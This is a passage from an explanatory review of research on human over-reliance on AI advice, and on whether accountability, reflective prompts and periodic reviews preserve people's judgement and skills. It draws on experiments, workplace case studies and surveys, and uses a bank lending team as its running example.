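In nearly all of these experiments, people learned the correct answer right after each decision. Jones and colleagues point out that at work, the result of financial or career advice may arrive late, and the result of a business decision depends on many things besides the advice.

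Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied what people change when a result follows a series of decisions. Their analysis covered 26 people who each played six rounds of a naval battle game. Once a minute, for up to seven minutes, players divided five aircraft between defending their own carrier and attacking the enemy's. One AI adviser recommended how many to use in defence, and another how many in attack. Players saw the final score at the end of each round.

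Neither adviser was ideal. Players tended to score best when they sent out defenders late and a few at a time, but the defence AI favoured sending them immediately and together. The timing of attacks mattered less. Yet after a bad round, players who had been attacking early often switched to attacking late and didn't change how they defended. Parakh and Feigh conclude that the players had blamed the wrong decision and the wrong adviser.

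The evidence for this is weaker than the conclusion implies. The main analysis of attack timing covers only pairs of rounds in which the player kept the same defensive strategy, so it leaves out anyone who responded to a loss by changing it. Other data show that players who had followed the defence AI's pattern often changed after a bad round. Parakh and Feigh inferred blame from behaviour instead of asking players to explain their choices. They also had no group that received immediate feedback, so they can't show that the delay caused the problem. Players could also see a running score during play.

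When a bank loan defaults because the AI overestimated the applicant's income, the loan officers might mistakenly respond by asking for longer employment histories. A structured review could do better than an officer working alone, because several people can go back through the file and ask which judgement was wrong. In Khanna and colleagues' experiment, structured questions helped people find faults, but nobody had to trace a bad result through a chain of human decisions.

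A review would also give feedback on a schedule that none of these experiments tested. Officers would receive a batch of results long after deciding, then work on new files without feedback until the next meeting. The experiments tested reliance only within a single session, so it is unknown whether any change would last between meetings.

### Outcomes nobody sees

The bank never learns whether a declined applicant would have repaid, so it can review repayment outcomes only for applicants it approved. Suppose it receives 1,000 applications, and the AI counts as right if it recommends approving someone who would repay or declining someone who would default.

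| | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommends approving | 760 | 40 |
| AI recommends declining | 80 | 120 |

The AI is right in 880 cases, or 88%. If officers always follow it, they make 800 loans and see 760 repaid. A review of those loans makes the AI appear to be right 95% of the time, and doesn't show the 80 good applicants it turned away. Judging by the students who saw a perfect record, officers might then trust the system even more.

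Overruling the AI can have the opposite effect, making it look less accurate than it is. Suppose the AI recommended declining 200 applicants, and officers approved the 20 who looked strongest. If 16 of them repaid, the review would find that the AI was wrong in 80% of those cases, although it was wrong about only 40% of the 200. Officers who assumed the 80% applied to the whole group would start overruling the AI on weaker applicants.

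In the experiments, the researchers knew every correct answer, but a bank's records are incomplete. The results are therefore weak evidence of what people would learn from those records, and more frequent meetings would not fill the gaps.

The bank could fill some of these gaps by lending to a small random sample of applicants it would otherwise decline. This is expensive, because about 12 of 20 such loans drawn from the 200 applicants in the example would default. Getting an independent opinion on a sample of declined files would take days instead of years, but officers still wouldn't know whether the applicants would have repaid.

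## Experiments on accountability and prompts to reflect

A loan officer who knows that colleagues may review a decision next month could take more care when making it, whatever the review later finds. Psychologists use the term accountability for the expectation of having to justify a judgement to someone else. If accountability makes officers more careful, reviews could improve decisions even when the bank's records of outcomes are incomplete. The bank could also make officers stop and think before they finalise a decision. Researchers have tested both approaches, usually within a single session.

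### Expecting to answer for a decision

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment on the habit that accountability would have to overcome. Eighty students did a simulated flying task, keeping a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right.

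The aid stayed silent on 6 of the 100 events. On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six, and students without it missed 0.18. The aid gave wrong instructions on six other events, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these even though the other instruments contradicted them. Students did this despite underrating the aid, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. A review that only lowers officers' opinion of their AI system might therefore not get them to open the files.

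The aid still helped overall, since students who had it responded correctly to about 89 events, against 84 for the others.

In a later experiment, published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some students that they would have to justify their performance. Those who expected to answer for the accuracy of their decisions, or for their performance overall, showed less automation bias. In a thesis on the subject, Wilkins cites this result alongside earlier work by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that accountability can reduce some biases and lead to more complex thought. But Wilkins notes that little of the research on accountability involves automation.

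Professional pilots responded differently. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of highly automated aircraft fly scenarios in which the automation sometimes failed. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance, but those who said they felt more accountable double-checked the automation more. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports a similar link among students and commercial pilots, and those who felt accountable also made fewer errors.

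These links are correlations. A conscientious pilot may feel more accountable and also check more, without one causing the other. Pilots also answer for their passengers' safety every day, so an experimenter's instruction may add little to the accountability they already feel. Loan officers are probably more like the pilots than the students, because they already answer for their loans, so an extra meeting may not make them feel much more responsible.

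Accountability may matter more when the automation is poor. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students tried to tell friends from enemies in a simulated combat task, with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more mistakes, unless they were held accountable. The accountable students seem to have made up for the aid's errors by relying on it less or looking harder. If so, a bank whose system is right 95% of the time would gain less from holding its staff accountable.

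Accountability can also change behaviour without making people more critical. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, 40 people managed resources together with an AI agent, and half of them expected to have to justify their strategy afterwards. That half took longer and shared more with the agent. The extra time suggests more thought, but sharing more is a form of cooperation, and the task did not test whether people could spot bad advice.

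### What the reviewers ask about

Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research in 1999 and concluded that accountability improves thinking only under certain conditions. It works best when people learn, before they make up their minds, that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also care about accuracy, and care more about how people reached the decision than about how it turned out.

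Lerner and Tetlock call these last two kinds process accountability and outcome accountability. In the lending team, process accountability means that an officer has to explain which documents they opened and what they made of them, while outcome accountability means having to explain why a loan went bad. Most loans are repaid whether or not anyone read the payslips, so outcome accountability gives officers little reason to read them, as the earlier arithmetic on skipped checks also suggests.

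Process accountability has a weakness too. If officers learn that reviewers look for a note about the payslips, they can write the note without thinking about the payslips.

The condition about unknown views is hard to meet in an office, where everyone soon learns what the manager wants to hear. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, note that accountable people often try harder and decide better, but can decide worse when they anticipate what a third party would prefer. If the manager asks officers to defend every decision to overrule the AI but never a decision to follow it, following the AI becomes the safe choice, and expecting a review meeting would increase over-reliance. Reviewers could avoid this by asking for reasons in both cases.

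### When someone else is checking too

People often put in less effort when they share responsibility with others, which psychologists call social loafing. In 2023, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch tested whether this also happens when the teammate is a robot. They asked 42 people to look for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and half received boards that a robot had already inspected. Both groups spent about the same amount of time on the boards and looked over about the same share of them. But towards the end, after the robot had proved reliable, the people working with it caught fewer of the defects it had missed. They were apparently paying less attention to what they looked at. A bank would not notice this from a log of the files its officers had opened.

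A second human checker may not help either. Another experiment in Skitka's NASA report compared people working alone with two-person crews, and also varied their training and whether they were prompted to verify the automation. In results published in 2000, Skitka's group reported that crews were as likely as individuals to miss events the automation had missed and to follow its wrong instructions. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong instructions, but not less likely to miss events.

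An expected review is therefore most likely to raise effort when officers see themselves as the last people who can stop a bad loan and know they may have to explain how they judged it. It is more likely to lower effort when they see the AI, a colleague or the reviewers as another safeguard. Officers may be more likely to see the monthly meeting as a safeguard if their manager presents it as part of the bank's quality control.

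### Making people think before they accept advice

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they can accept advice. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where a checklist or a planned pause interrupts a quick judgement. Zana Buçinca and colleagues applied it to AI advice in a 2021 experiment with 199 people. In one design, people had to make their own decision before seeing the AI's recommendation. On average, the forcing designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing a recommendation and an explanation. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

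The benefit also depends on the person. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (de Jong, 2026) notes that Buçinca's designs worked best for people who enjoy thinking hard, or have a high "need for cognition". In their own experiment, de Jong and colleagues found that people engaged with the forcing step when they felt able to work out the answer, and otherwise relied on the AI. If loan officers behave the same way, prompts would help least with the files they find hardest.

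#### Questions about an AI system's plan

AI systems now often produce a plan and a long draft instead of a single recommendation. The 214-person experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, described earlier, used this kind of output. It tested a question about the plan's hidden assumptions and a what-if question, separately and together. Each participant reviewed five writing tasks, and three of the plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step.

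People who got the assumptions question accepted flawed work least often, but the only statistically significant difference in this over-reliance was between them and the people who got the what-if question. Neither group differed significantly from the control group, which got no question. The groups did not differ significantly in under-reliance or overall mental workload.

A second analysis in the same paper, which adjusts for the task and for differences between people, gives the opposite result. It puts accuracy at 33% with the assumptions question, 52% with no prompt and 58% with the what-if question. But it also shows people doing better on tasks that contained an error, whereas the raw results show them doing worse. One explanation is that the adjusted model was predicting wrong answers instead of right ones. If so, people would have been more accurate with the assumptions question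 than with no prompt. As published, the two analyses conflict, so the experiment is weak evidence that either prompt works.

#### Machines that ask instead of advising

Even people who record their own view first must then make sense of an answer the AI reached separately. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke argue in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* that this makes people reason backwards from the AI's output, which can introduce bias. They discuss an alternative, the reflection machine, which makes no recommendation and asks questions based on the data and the person's own analysis. Their paper is conceptual and includes no experiment.

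Tian, Amin and Yin (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making*, built and tested a system of this kind. Their 402 participants judged whether houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. For the group with the new system, each decision went as follows:

1. The person chose a price band, ticked the features of the house that supported the choice and gave a confidence rating.
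2. The system looked for weaknesses in that argument, such as an important feature the person had left out or a strong case for a different price.
3. It asked how the person's confidence would change if, for example, they took the kitchen's quality into account.
4. It then gave its own estimate of the change, along with figures from past sales, and the person could revise the decision.

The system never revealed which price band it would have chosen. Another group simply saw the AI's recommendation, its confidence and an explanation.

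| | AI recommendation | Questions about the person's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | 67.0% | 54.3% |
| Under-reliance | 20.2% | 28.1% |
| Mental demand (out of 5) | 3.3 | 3.9 |

The questions reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance, both by statistically significant amounts. The AI was right about 80% of the houses, so over 100 houses, people answering the questions would agree with about 2.5 fewer wrong predictions and 6.3 fewer right ones than people who saw recommendations. Tian and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between the two groups. But of the two, only the group that saw recommendations was significantly more accurate than people with no AI.

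Sensitivity, calculated from the group averages with the formulas of signal detection theory, rises only from about 0.39 to 0.47, while the criterion drops from 0.64 to 0.34. The questions seem mainly to have made people less inclined to agree with the AI and only slightly better at telling when it was wrong.

People who answered the questions never saw the AI's recommendation, so they may have over-relied on it less because it was hidden, not because of the questions. Another group saw evidence for and against every price band, but also no recommendation. When their first answer differed from the AI's, they switched to the AI's answer 39% of the time, about as often as people who saw the recommendation (41%). People who answered the questions switched only 24% of the time, so hiding the recommendation is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

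The questions took effort, and of the 102 people who gave a usable opinion, 75 would have preferred a plain recommendation and 22 preferred the questions. Some said the system gave them too much information or made them doubt themselves.

Over-reliance fell significantly only among people who knew something about the property market, were very familiar with AI or had a degree. These results come from splitting the sample several ways, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The results are still somewhat encouraging for loan officers, who know their field better than most participants knew house prices.

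#### Other ways of presenting advice

Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, compared six designs in an experiment on choosing meals for people with diabetes. Each of the 108 participants answered 20 questions, first alone, then with the AI's suggestion and then with one of the six designs added. In 203 cases, the AI was wrong and the person's first answer had been right, and in 94 of those the person ended up with a wrong answer.

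In one design, the AI asked questions to make people reflect on its suggestion. This did not significantly improve accuracy. Chen and colleagues suggest that the questions demanded too much of people, but with only 18 people per design, the experiment could also have missed a useful effect. Their paper is inconsistent about which designs did improve accuracy. The abstract and the results section both list showing people how confident the AI was, but the abstract adds written explanations and charts of past performance, while the results section adds visual explanations.

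*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a preregistered experiment on different ways of breaking down AI advice for users, also found that people can become more sceptical without becoming more discerning. Participants overruled the AI in 30.5% of trials, and in about two-thirds of those cases the AI had been right. The designs changed how often people followed the advice but not how well they distinguished good advice from bad.

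Prompts may do more good if they appear only when someone needs them. In the experiments described earlier, Srinivasan and Thomason improved final decisions by 8% to 20% when they showed counterarguments only when trust was high. In one version of the task, people with high trust who saw counterarguments every time did worse than people who saw none. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that people look less closely at counterarguments they see every time.

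### After the prompts are gone

Periodic reviews are supposed to have a lasting effect, so the most relevant test of a prompt is how people perform without it. Of the three recent studies of prompts, only the one on house prices included such a test. Participants priced five houses alone, then ten with whatever help their group was given, then five more alone. Their improvement from the first five to the last five did not differ significantly between groups, including the group that never had AI.

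This is some evidence against a quick learning effect, but the test had only five houses, so a single answer changes a person's score by 20 percentage points. Tian and colleagues also suspect that the people who had answered the questions were tired by the end. The last five houses came with no AI advice, so the test measured unaided performance, not whether people had become better at questioning a recommendation.

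Ghosh et al. and Chen et al. kept their prompts in place for every task, so their results only show what people do while a prompt is in front of them.

The effect could fade over months of use. De Jong compares repeated prompts to security warnings, which people learn to dismiss automatically. Worse, people might come to depend on the prompts and stop questioning AI output unless prompted. The prompts would then replace the habit they were meant to build, and removing them would leave people worse off. This argument is untested because the experiments have been too short.

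The time a prompt takes also matters more at work than in an experiment. If a prompt added three minutes to each of the lending team's 200 monthly decisions, it would take ten hours of staff time, as much as a 100-minute meeting of six officers. De Jong expects reflective steps to work poorly in workplaces that reward speed, and experienced staff to find them tedious or ignore them.

None of these experiments compared a prompt with a later review, so they don't show which works better. A prompt has practical advantages, because it reaches every file and comes before the decision. There is better evidence that debriefs improve performance on later tasks, though little of it comes from ordinary work or involves AI.

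The bank could prompt officers for their own view before the recommendation appears and review their answers at a monthly meeting. Switching the prompt off for a random share of files would show whether officers still looked for problems without it.

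## Case studies of firms that use and check automated work

Most of the experiments on feedback, accountability and prompts lasted a single session. Case studies can cover months or years in the same workplace, so they can show how a problem develops and why regular checks fail to catch it, but not whether reviews work on average. A single organisation has no comparison group, and researchers often choose one where something has gone wrong.

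None of the organisations below directly tested regular reviews by measuring staff's judgement before and after introducing them. The closest case is a hospital group where cancer specialists could see how their colleagues had handled an AI system's suggestions. The most detailed is an accounting firm whose managers noticed a loss of skill only after they had withdrawn the software that caused it. In both cases, most of the evidence is what people said about their own work. There is little other evidence. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists only the contested Polish colonoscopy study, lessons from aviation and some small or correlational findings as field evidence that using AI makes people less capable without it.

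### An accounting firm that lost a skill

In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) studied a firm with nearly 1,000 employees that does other companies' accounts. Part of its work is fixed-asset accounting, which means recording how machines, cars, buildings and the like lose value over time.

This is difficult in Finland, where the firm operates, because company accounts and tax returns follow different rules. Suppose a client buys a machine for €100,000 and writes off €10,000 a year in its accounts, while the tax rules let it write off a quarter of the remaining value each year. The machine's recorded value then differs by €15,000 after one year and €23,750 after two. The accountant has to track these differences for every asset. A mismatch left uncorrected for several years becomes very hard to trace.

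In 2008, the firm introduced software that did nearly all of this. Accountants entered the price of each asset and the method for writing it off, and the software did the calculations and filled in a copy of the tax form. It followed fixed rules and did not learn from data, so it was not AI in the current sense.

The software also rarely made mistakes, so the accountants had few wrong answers to follow. The case is therefore about complacency and skill erosion, not over-reliance as defined earlier. Software that failed more often might have kept the accountants more alert, as the weaker AI seems to have done for Dell'Acqua's recruiters.

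In 2015, senior managers replaced the firm's accounting systems with a single system that had no special functions for fixed assets. The accountants had to go back to spreadsheets, and some found that they no longer knew how to do the work.

The researchers learned of this by chance in late 2016, while interviewing staff about automation in general. They did 25 interviews, the last in 2020, with 16 people: 13 at the firm, two at the software company and one at a national association of accounting firms. Only four of the employees had experienced the loss of skill, and they were recalling past years. Nobody had tested their skills before, during or after they used the software.

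*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018), an earlier paper on the same firm by Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, draws on 18 interviews. It reports that the firm used the software for over a decade, while the later paper reports seven years.

### How relying on the software weakened the skill

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss as a loop, in which each step makes the next more likely:

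1. The task is a burden. Accountants can make it easier by becoming good at it, which takes long practice, or by handing it to the software, which helps immediately.
2. The software works, so they rely on it more and stop expecting problems.
3. They pay less attention to what the software is doing, to keeping their own knowledge up to date and to whether the results are right.
4. They forget what they knew and don't learn new rules as the law changes.
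5. Doing the task without the software becomes harder, which gives them another reason to rely on it.

A second feedback loop involved the managers. The software saved time, so the firm performed better and its managers saw no need to insist on training. That left the accountants with even less reason to maintain their skills.

The researchers built this model from the interviews, so the interviews cannot also serve as a test of it. Professional accountants who later assessed the model thought it applied to their work, which makes it more plausible but does not show how common the problem is.

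The firm had not simply abandoned its staff to the software. It had some safeguard for each of the three kinds of attention in step 3:

| What accountants needed to do | Safeguard | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Understand what the software was doing | The software could explain its calculations | They rarely used this function |
| Keep up with the rules | One accountant, the "key user", went to outside training and taught the others | The firm encouraged the others to attend outside training but didn't require it, and never assessed their skills |
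| Check the results | Accountants were legally responsible for the tax reports | They sent reports to the tax office without examining them further |

One accountant, whom the researchers call Amy, recalled that she often lost interest during internal training because the software would apply any new rule anyway. Another, Mary, said that when the tax office had a question, she copied and pasted the answer the software suggested. All three safeguards relied on people choosing to make an effort that seemed unnecessary.

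### Why nobody noticed

The managers thought everything was going well. The accountants had more time for other work and were happier with their jobs. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues reported in 2018 that neither auditors nor the tax office had complained about the software's reports, which the accountants took as confirmation that they could trust the software. The accountants couldn't do the task without it, but they hadn't discovered this because they never had to try.

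Some of the firm's staff had little skill to lose. Amy had not done this kind of accounting before the firm bought the software, so she had never learned the manual procedure. The firm's problem was partly that staff had lost skills and partly that it had not trained newer employees.

The gap in knowledge also made it harder to change systems. The accountants told managers which features they wanted in the new system, but didn't know everything the old software had done for them. One recalled that people had left out a "luxury feature" without realising that it allocated the differences between the accounts and the tax records. Months after the change, clients and the tax office began asking why balance sheets didn't match. Nobody had made the allocations, and Amy said the accountants hadn't known that someone needed to. The firm had to hire consultants from the software company to trace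 the errors.

Poor planning may explain part of this. The managers replaced a specialised tool with a general one without finding out what the old one did, and the accountants suddenly had much more work. Even skilled accountants might have made mistakes in those conditions. The interviews cannot show how many of the problems came from lost skill and how many from how the firm handled the change.

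If the firm had reviewed its tax reports monthly, it would have found nearly all of them correct, and its managers would probably have felt even more confident. Carol, who ran the unit and knew the task well, learned far more by asking one of the accountants where some figures in a tax report came from. The accountant said they came from the software's report.

A reviewer could have asked the same thing at any time in those seven years. The loan officers could likewise choose a few approved applications each month and explain, without reading out the AI's reasons, why each applicant can afford the loan. Their explanations would give reviewers useful information even when the AI was right and the loan was sound.

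### How the firm recovered

The accountants taught themselves the task again. They could still open old client records in the discontinued software, so they compared their own results with the software's and tried to work out how the software had produced its results. They also studied the tax rules and asked colleagues in other departments for help.

The firm organised workshops in which accountants solved example cases, and sent them on courses run by the Chamber of Commerce. This time, managers made attendance compulsory. Accountants also wrote manuals. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues judged that the accountants' skills were clearly improving by mid-2017, but they based this on interviews, without test scores or error rates to support it.

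The case study also cannot show which of these measures helped most. The accountants did the task by hand every day, which alone might have restored much of their skill. The workshops gave them cases to solve, which is closer to practice than to a discussion of past work. The case study therefore provides no evidence that discussing old reports would have been enough.

The key user, who was responsible for keeping everyone's knowledge up to date, left soon after the firm decided to withdraw the software. The firm later tried to automate some of the repetitive steps again. It also wanted team members to solve problems among themselves before turning to the team leader, perhaps because it had seen the danger of leaving knowledge with one person.

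Two of the researchers, Esko Penttinen and Joona Ruissalo, gave advice based on this work in an interview with Athow (2025), *Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI could have a devastating...*. Ruissalo recommended periodic audits in which staff justify the output they have accepted, regular workshops on complex or unusual cases, and places to train without automation. These suggestions address what went wrong at the firm, but the firm did not try periodic audits while it was using the software, so the case cannot show whether audits would have preserved anyone's skills.

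### Audit firms that check the tools

Large firms may have more formal checks than this one did, but those checks can still leave out the people using the tools. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the UK, examined how the country's six largest audit firms approve and monitor the automated tools that auditors use to assess risks and gather evidence. Some of these tools include AI, which can search all of a company's transactions for unusual ones.

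The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) found that most of the firms had well-established procedures for testing a tool before auditors could use it. Once tools were in use, the firms mainly counted how many audit teams used the most popular ones, typically to manage software licences. None formally measured how the tools affected audit quality, and the FRC encouraged them to start.

The firms did repeat some checks. Most tested a tool again when someone changed it. Two asked the person responsible for each tool to confirm every year whether there had been any significant changes or problems, and one required a new test at least every three years. The accounting firm's software would probably have passed all of these checks. They are technical audits in the sense used earlier, since they test the software and not how well auditors question its results.

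One firm also tracked how often auditors used certain tools and compared the figures with a target. Such figures are hard to interpret because frequent use could mean that a tool helps auditors find problems, or that they have stopped looking for problems in other ways. A target could also discourage auditors from setting aside a tool that doesn't suit a particular client.

The lack of monitoring does not mean that audits got worse. The FRC notes that firms may consider the tools when, for example, they investigate the causes of a problem. But such an investigation starts only after somebody has found a problem, so, like a review of only the loans that default, it can miss mistakes that nobody has noticed.

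These findings come mostly from what the firms told the regulator in 2024, along with their documents and a small sample of tools. The firms then used generative AI only for things like chatbots, not to gather audit evidence. Practice may have changed since. The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (March 2026) announced guidance on generative AI and AI agents, technologies that firms were adopting quickly.

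### Factories that discuss what the AI found

Some firms make time for staff to discuss AI results together. Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, describes two manufacturers that use or plan to use AI to predict from sensor readings when a machine will need repair (predictive maintenance).

One pump manufacturer uses AI to monitor the pumps it has installed at customers' sites. When the AI flags an unusual reading, technicians who know the pumps and analysts who know the data work together to find out what caused it and whether it matters. If they find the cause, they can add a rule to a simpler warning system, which can show people why it raised an alarm. The analysts also meet with the software's developers every week to improve the system.

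According to Herrmann, the technicians learn more about data this way and the analysts learn more about pumps. This is plausible, because each group has to explain its reasoning to people with different knowledge. But nobody measured whether either group became better at judging the AI's warnings. The weekly meetings are also mainly about improving the software, so they could succeed without improving anyone's judgement.

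The other company is a German car manufacturer whose chassis division has about 1,500 staff. Its system gave many false alarms during testing. Operators had to inspect the machine each time, which took so long that they began to let warnings accumulate and deal with the most urgent first. They could propose changes to the system if a warning proved false or a machine broke down without warning.

These operators get much better feedback than loan officers do. An inspection can quickly show that a warning was false, and a breakdown reveals a problem the system missed. Regular discussions might therefore teach a lending team much less, even if they worked well in the factory.

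Staff at the car manufacturer disagreed about who should be able to change the system. Managers considered limiting this to a few key users, partly because they feared operators would adjust the warnings to give themselves less work. Operators thought key users would know too little about individual machines. Another reason to be cautious about relying on key users is that the accounting firm lost much of its expertise when its key user left.

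Herrmann favours letting operators try out changes and having a team decide which to keep, checking them against past cases if necessary. Staff would also need time during normal work to consider why the AI gave a particular result, and confidence that colleagues and supervisors would welcome a challenge to it.

Herrmann sets out four levels of effort that a company can put into discussing its experience with AI:

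| Level | How staff discuss their experience with AI |
|---|---|
| 1 | The company doesn't plan any discussion |
| 2 | A few teams discuss it occasionally, or staff discuss exceptional cases |
| 3 | Staff across the company discuss it occasionally, or they do so systematically for certain tasks |
| 4 | Staff discuss it systematically across the company and with its partners |

The lending team's monthly meeting would be at the third level, because it is systematic but covers only one kind of task. Herrmann hypothesises that more effort of this sort will give people more control over AI and more chances to learn. The evidence for the car manufacturer comes from company documents and four interviews, and much of it concerns plans. The two cases are examples of what a company could do, but they do not show that one level produces better judgement than another.

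### A hospital where specialists saw one another's decisions

The case most like a retrospective comes from cancer care. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) followed the first year of an AI system that plans radiation treatment at a North American hospital group with five sites. The system proposes how to deliver enough radiation to a tumour while sparing healthy tissue, and specialists can change the plan. The researchers held 24 interviews, five workshops and 52 sessions in which people described their thinking as they worked. The 42 participants included doctors, medical physicists, administrators and dosimetrists, who draw up the plans.

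By the hospital's own figures, planning took 15% less time and the plans were slightly better. But after a few months, one specialist told the researchers, "My intuition is rusting." The researchers also watched a dosimetrist who used to make three or four plans by hand stop after one or two because the AI's plan looked good enough. No errors occurred and the plans remained acceptable, so the hospital would not have noticed the change from its figures.

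By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower and less skilled at planning by hand. In one workshop, a couple of dosimetrists made a plan without the AI and took longer than they used to. The exercise was informal and very small, so it is weak evidence of how much skill they had lost.

When staff became worried, the researchers added a display beside the AI's recommendation. It showed what colleagues had done in earlier cases, when and why. For example, a colleague might have changed a plan because a foreign patient's visa limited the time available for treatment, information the AI could not access. Only clinicians could see these records, and they could hide their names in them. The hospital also kept the records separate from staff performance data. These protections should have made people less afraid to admit that they had changed their minds or relied too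 much on the AI.

Participants said the display helped them question the AI. Seeing colleagues reject the AI's suggestions made some realise that they had been approving plans too quickly. Participants also went through the records together in workshops. One doctor described reminding tumour boards, where specialists discuss patients' treatment, of the AI's limits by bringing them cases in which staff had disagreed with it.

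This is encouraging, but it relies on self-reports. The Chilean students who held debriefs also felt they had learned more, but they performed no better. Participants here also had a reason to emphasise the value of human judgement, because many were worried about their professional future. One had used the records to persuade administrators that the hospital still needed two physicists on each shift.

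Ehsan and colleagues had no comparison group, and there was often no single right answer because several plans may suit the same patient, so they could not calculate over-reliance or under-reliance. The display also appeared while people were making new decisions, so any benefit may have come from an immediate reminder rather than from looking back. The tumour boards did look back at past decisions, but reviewing only disagreements misses errors that people and the AI share.

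The timing suggests that reviewing colleagues' decisions did not fully protect manual skill. Staff were examining the records at the workshop in the sixth month, but dosimetrists still described themselves as slower in the ninth. They may have lost the skill before the display arrived, and they might have lost more without the display. But seeing why a colleague rejected a plan does not give a dosimetrist practice at making one.

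A few people had found their own ways to practise. One made at least one plan a week without the AI. A physicist's team tried to predict the AI's plan before running the system, and the person who came closest won a free coffee. The game made everyone think before seeing the AI's plan, but it rewarded them for agreeing with the AI. If the loan officers played the same game, they might get better at imitating their system's mistakes. To avoid this, they would need to compare their predictions with an independent assessment of the loan.

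Near the end of the project, the researchers asked seven hospital staff who were new to the study how to improve it. The staff proposed monthly sessions of planning without AI, and an alert when someone approved a plan almost instantly. There are no results for either idea yet. If the hospital timed the monthly sessions and asked independent specialists to rate the plans, it would have a record of unaided performance, which the accounting firm never had.

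## Surveys and official guidance on reviewing AI use

Surveys reach many more people than case studies, which look closely at a few workplaces, but surveys depend on how well people can describe their own thinking. Lee and colleagues collected the 936 examples of AI use at work described earlier from 319 people, recruited online, who used generative AI in their jobs at least once a week. About 72% were under 35, and 97% used ChatGPT. Six of the seven researchers work at Microsoft, which sells generative AI tools.

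### Confidence in the AI

For each example, participants rated from one to five how confident they were that the AI could do the task, that they could do it without AI and that they could evaluate what the AI produced. The more confident people were in the AI, the less often they reported thinking critically, and each extra point of confidence went with about half the odds of reporting it. Halving the odds would lower the survey's average chance of reporting critical thinking from 59% to about 42%.

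Participants' confidence in their own abilities showed the opposite pattern. Each extra point of confidence in doing the task alone was associated with about 30% higher odds of reporting critical thinking, and each extra point of confidence in evaluating the AI's output with 36% higher odds. The evidence for these two links is weaker.

People's general trust in AI made no detectable difference once the researchers accounted for these ratings. A manager might therefore learn little by asking loan officers whether they trust the bank's system, and would probably learn more by asking how sure they were of its recommendation on a particular file and what they checked.

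People who said they tend to reflect on their work also reported more critical thinking when using AI. This doesn't show that regular reviews help, because a personal habit of reflection is different from a monthly meeting. Both answers were also self-reported, and people who like to appear thoughtful may have overstated both.

### Why the survey cannot show a decline

Lee and colleagues questioned each person once. To find out whether critical thinking had declined, they would have needed an earlier measurement of the same people or a comparison with similar people who did not use AI.

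The link with confidence could also have several explanations. Confidence in the AI may make people check less. Or they may have checked it many times, found it reliable and reasonably stopped. Easy tasks could produce the same pattern, since people would trust the AI with them and see little to think about. Lee and colleagues say their analysis does not establish causation, and they recommend studies that follow people over time.

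The answers about effort are just as hard to interpret. Participants said evaluation took less effort with AI in 55% of the examples where evaluation was relevant, and more effort in 16%. Those who reported less effort may have thought just as carefully with the AI's help, left the thinking to the AI or thought less altogether. Lee and colleagues also noticed that some participants confused doing less work with doing less critical thinking, especially when they were happy with the result.

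The 59% figure may be too high or too low. Before answering, participants saw examples of critical thinking, such as checking the tone of an email. The examples made the question clearer but may also have encouraged people to count very small checks.

### What workers check, and what stops them

Asked to describe their checks in their own words, 125 of the 319 participants said they compared the output with clear requirements, such as whether code ran, and 114 said they compared it with outside sources. Only 23 mentioned checking the references the AI gave.

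These are all checks on current output. Lee and colleagues asked about particular tasks, not later meetings, so the survey does not show how many participants ever went back over past decisions. The table lists the main obstacles to critical thinking that participants mentioned, which a review would have to overcome. The effects in the right-hand column are plausible but untested.

| Obstacle | People who mentioned it | What a review might do |
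|---|---|---|
| They trusted or relied on the AI | 83 | Show them its errors, if reviewers find any |
| They could not get the AI to improve its answer | 72 | Let colleagues share what worked |
| They could not judge the AI's answer | 58 | Little, unless it includes training in the subject |
| The task seemed unimportant | 55 | Show which small tasks had serious results |
| They had no time | 44 | Nothing, and the meeting takes time too |
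| Checking was not part of their job | 11 | Make clear who is responsible |

More people may have faced each obstacle than mentioned it. One participant's colleagues had criticised a document that ChatGPT helped her write, which is the kind of feedback a review provides, but she did not know how she could have improved it. Another left verification to a different part of the team, and officers might do the same if they expect the monthly meeting to catch mistakes.

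### What is known about firms

The available figures on firms are much cruder. In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), the company executive Tony Bader cites OECD data showing that 20.2% of firms used AI in 2025, up from 8.7% two years earlier. He also cites a Forum report which found that fewer than 1% of organisations have put responsible AI fully into practice in a "comprehensive and anticipatory way".

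A firm could hold excellent monthly reviews without meeting that demanding standard. Neither figure measures how many firms check AI output, how often they check it or whether they re-examine past decisions. The UK audit regulator did look at checking in its review, but only at six firms in one profession.

### What the advice rests on

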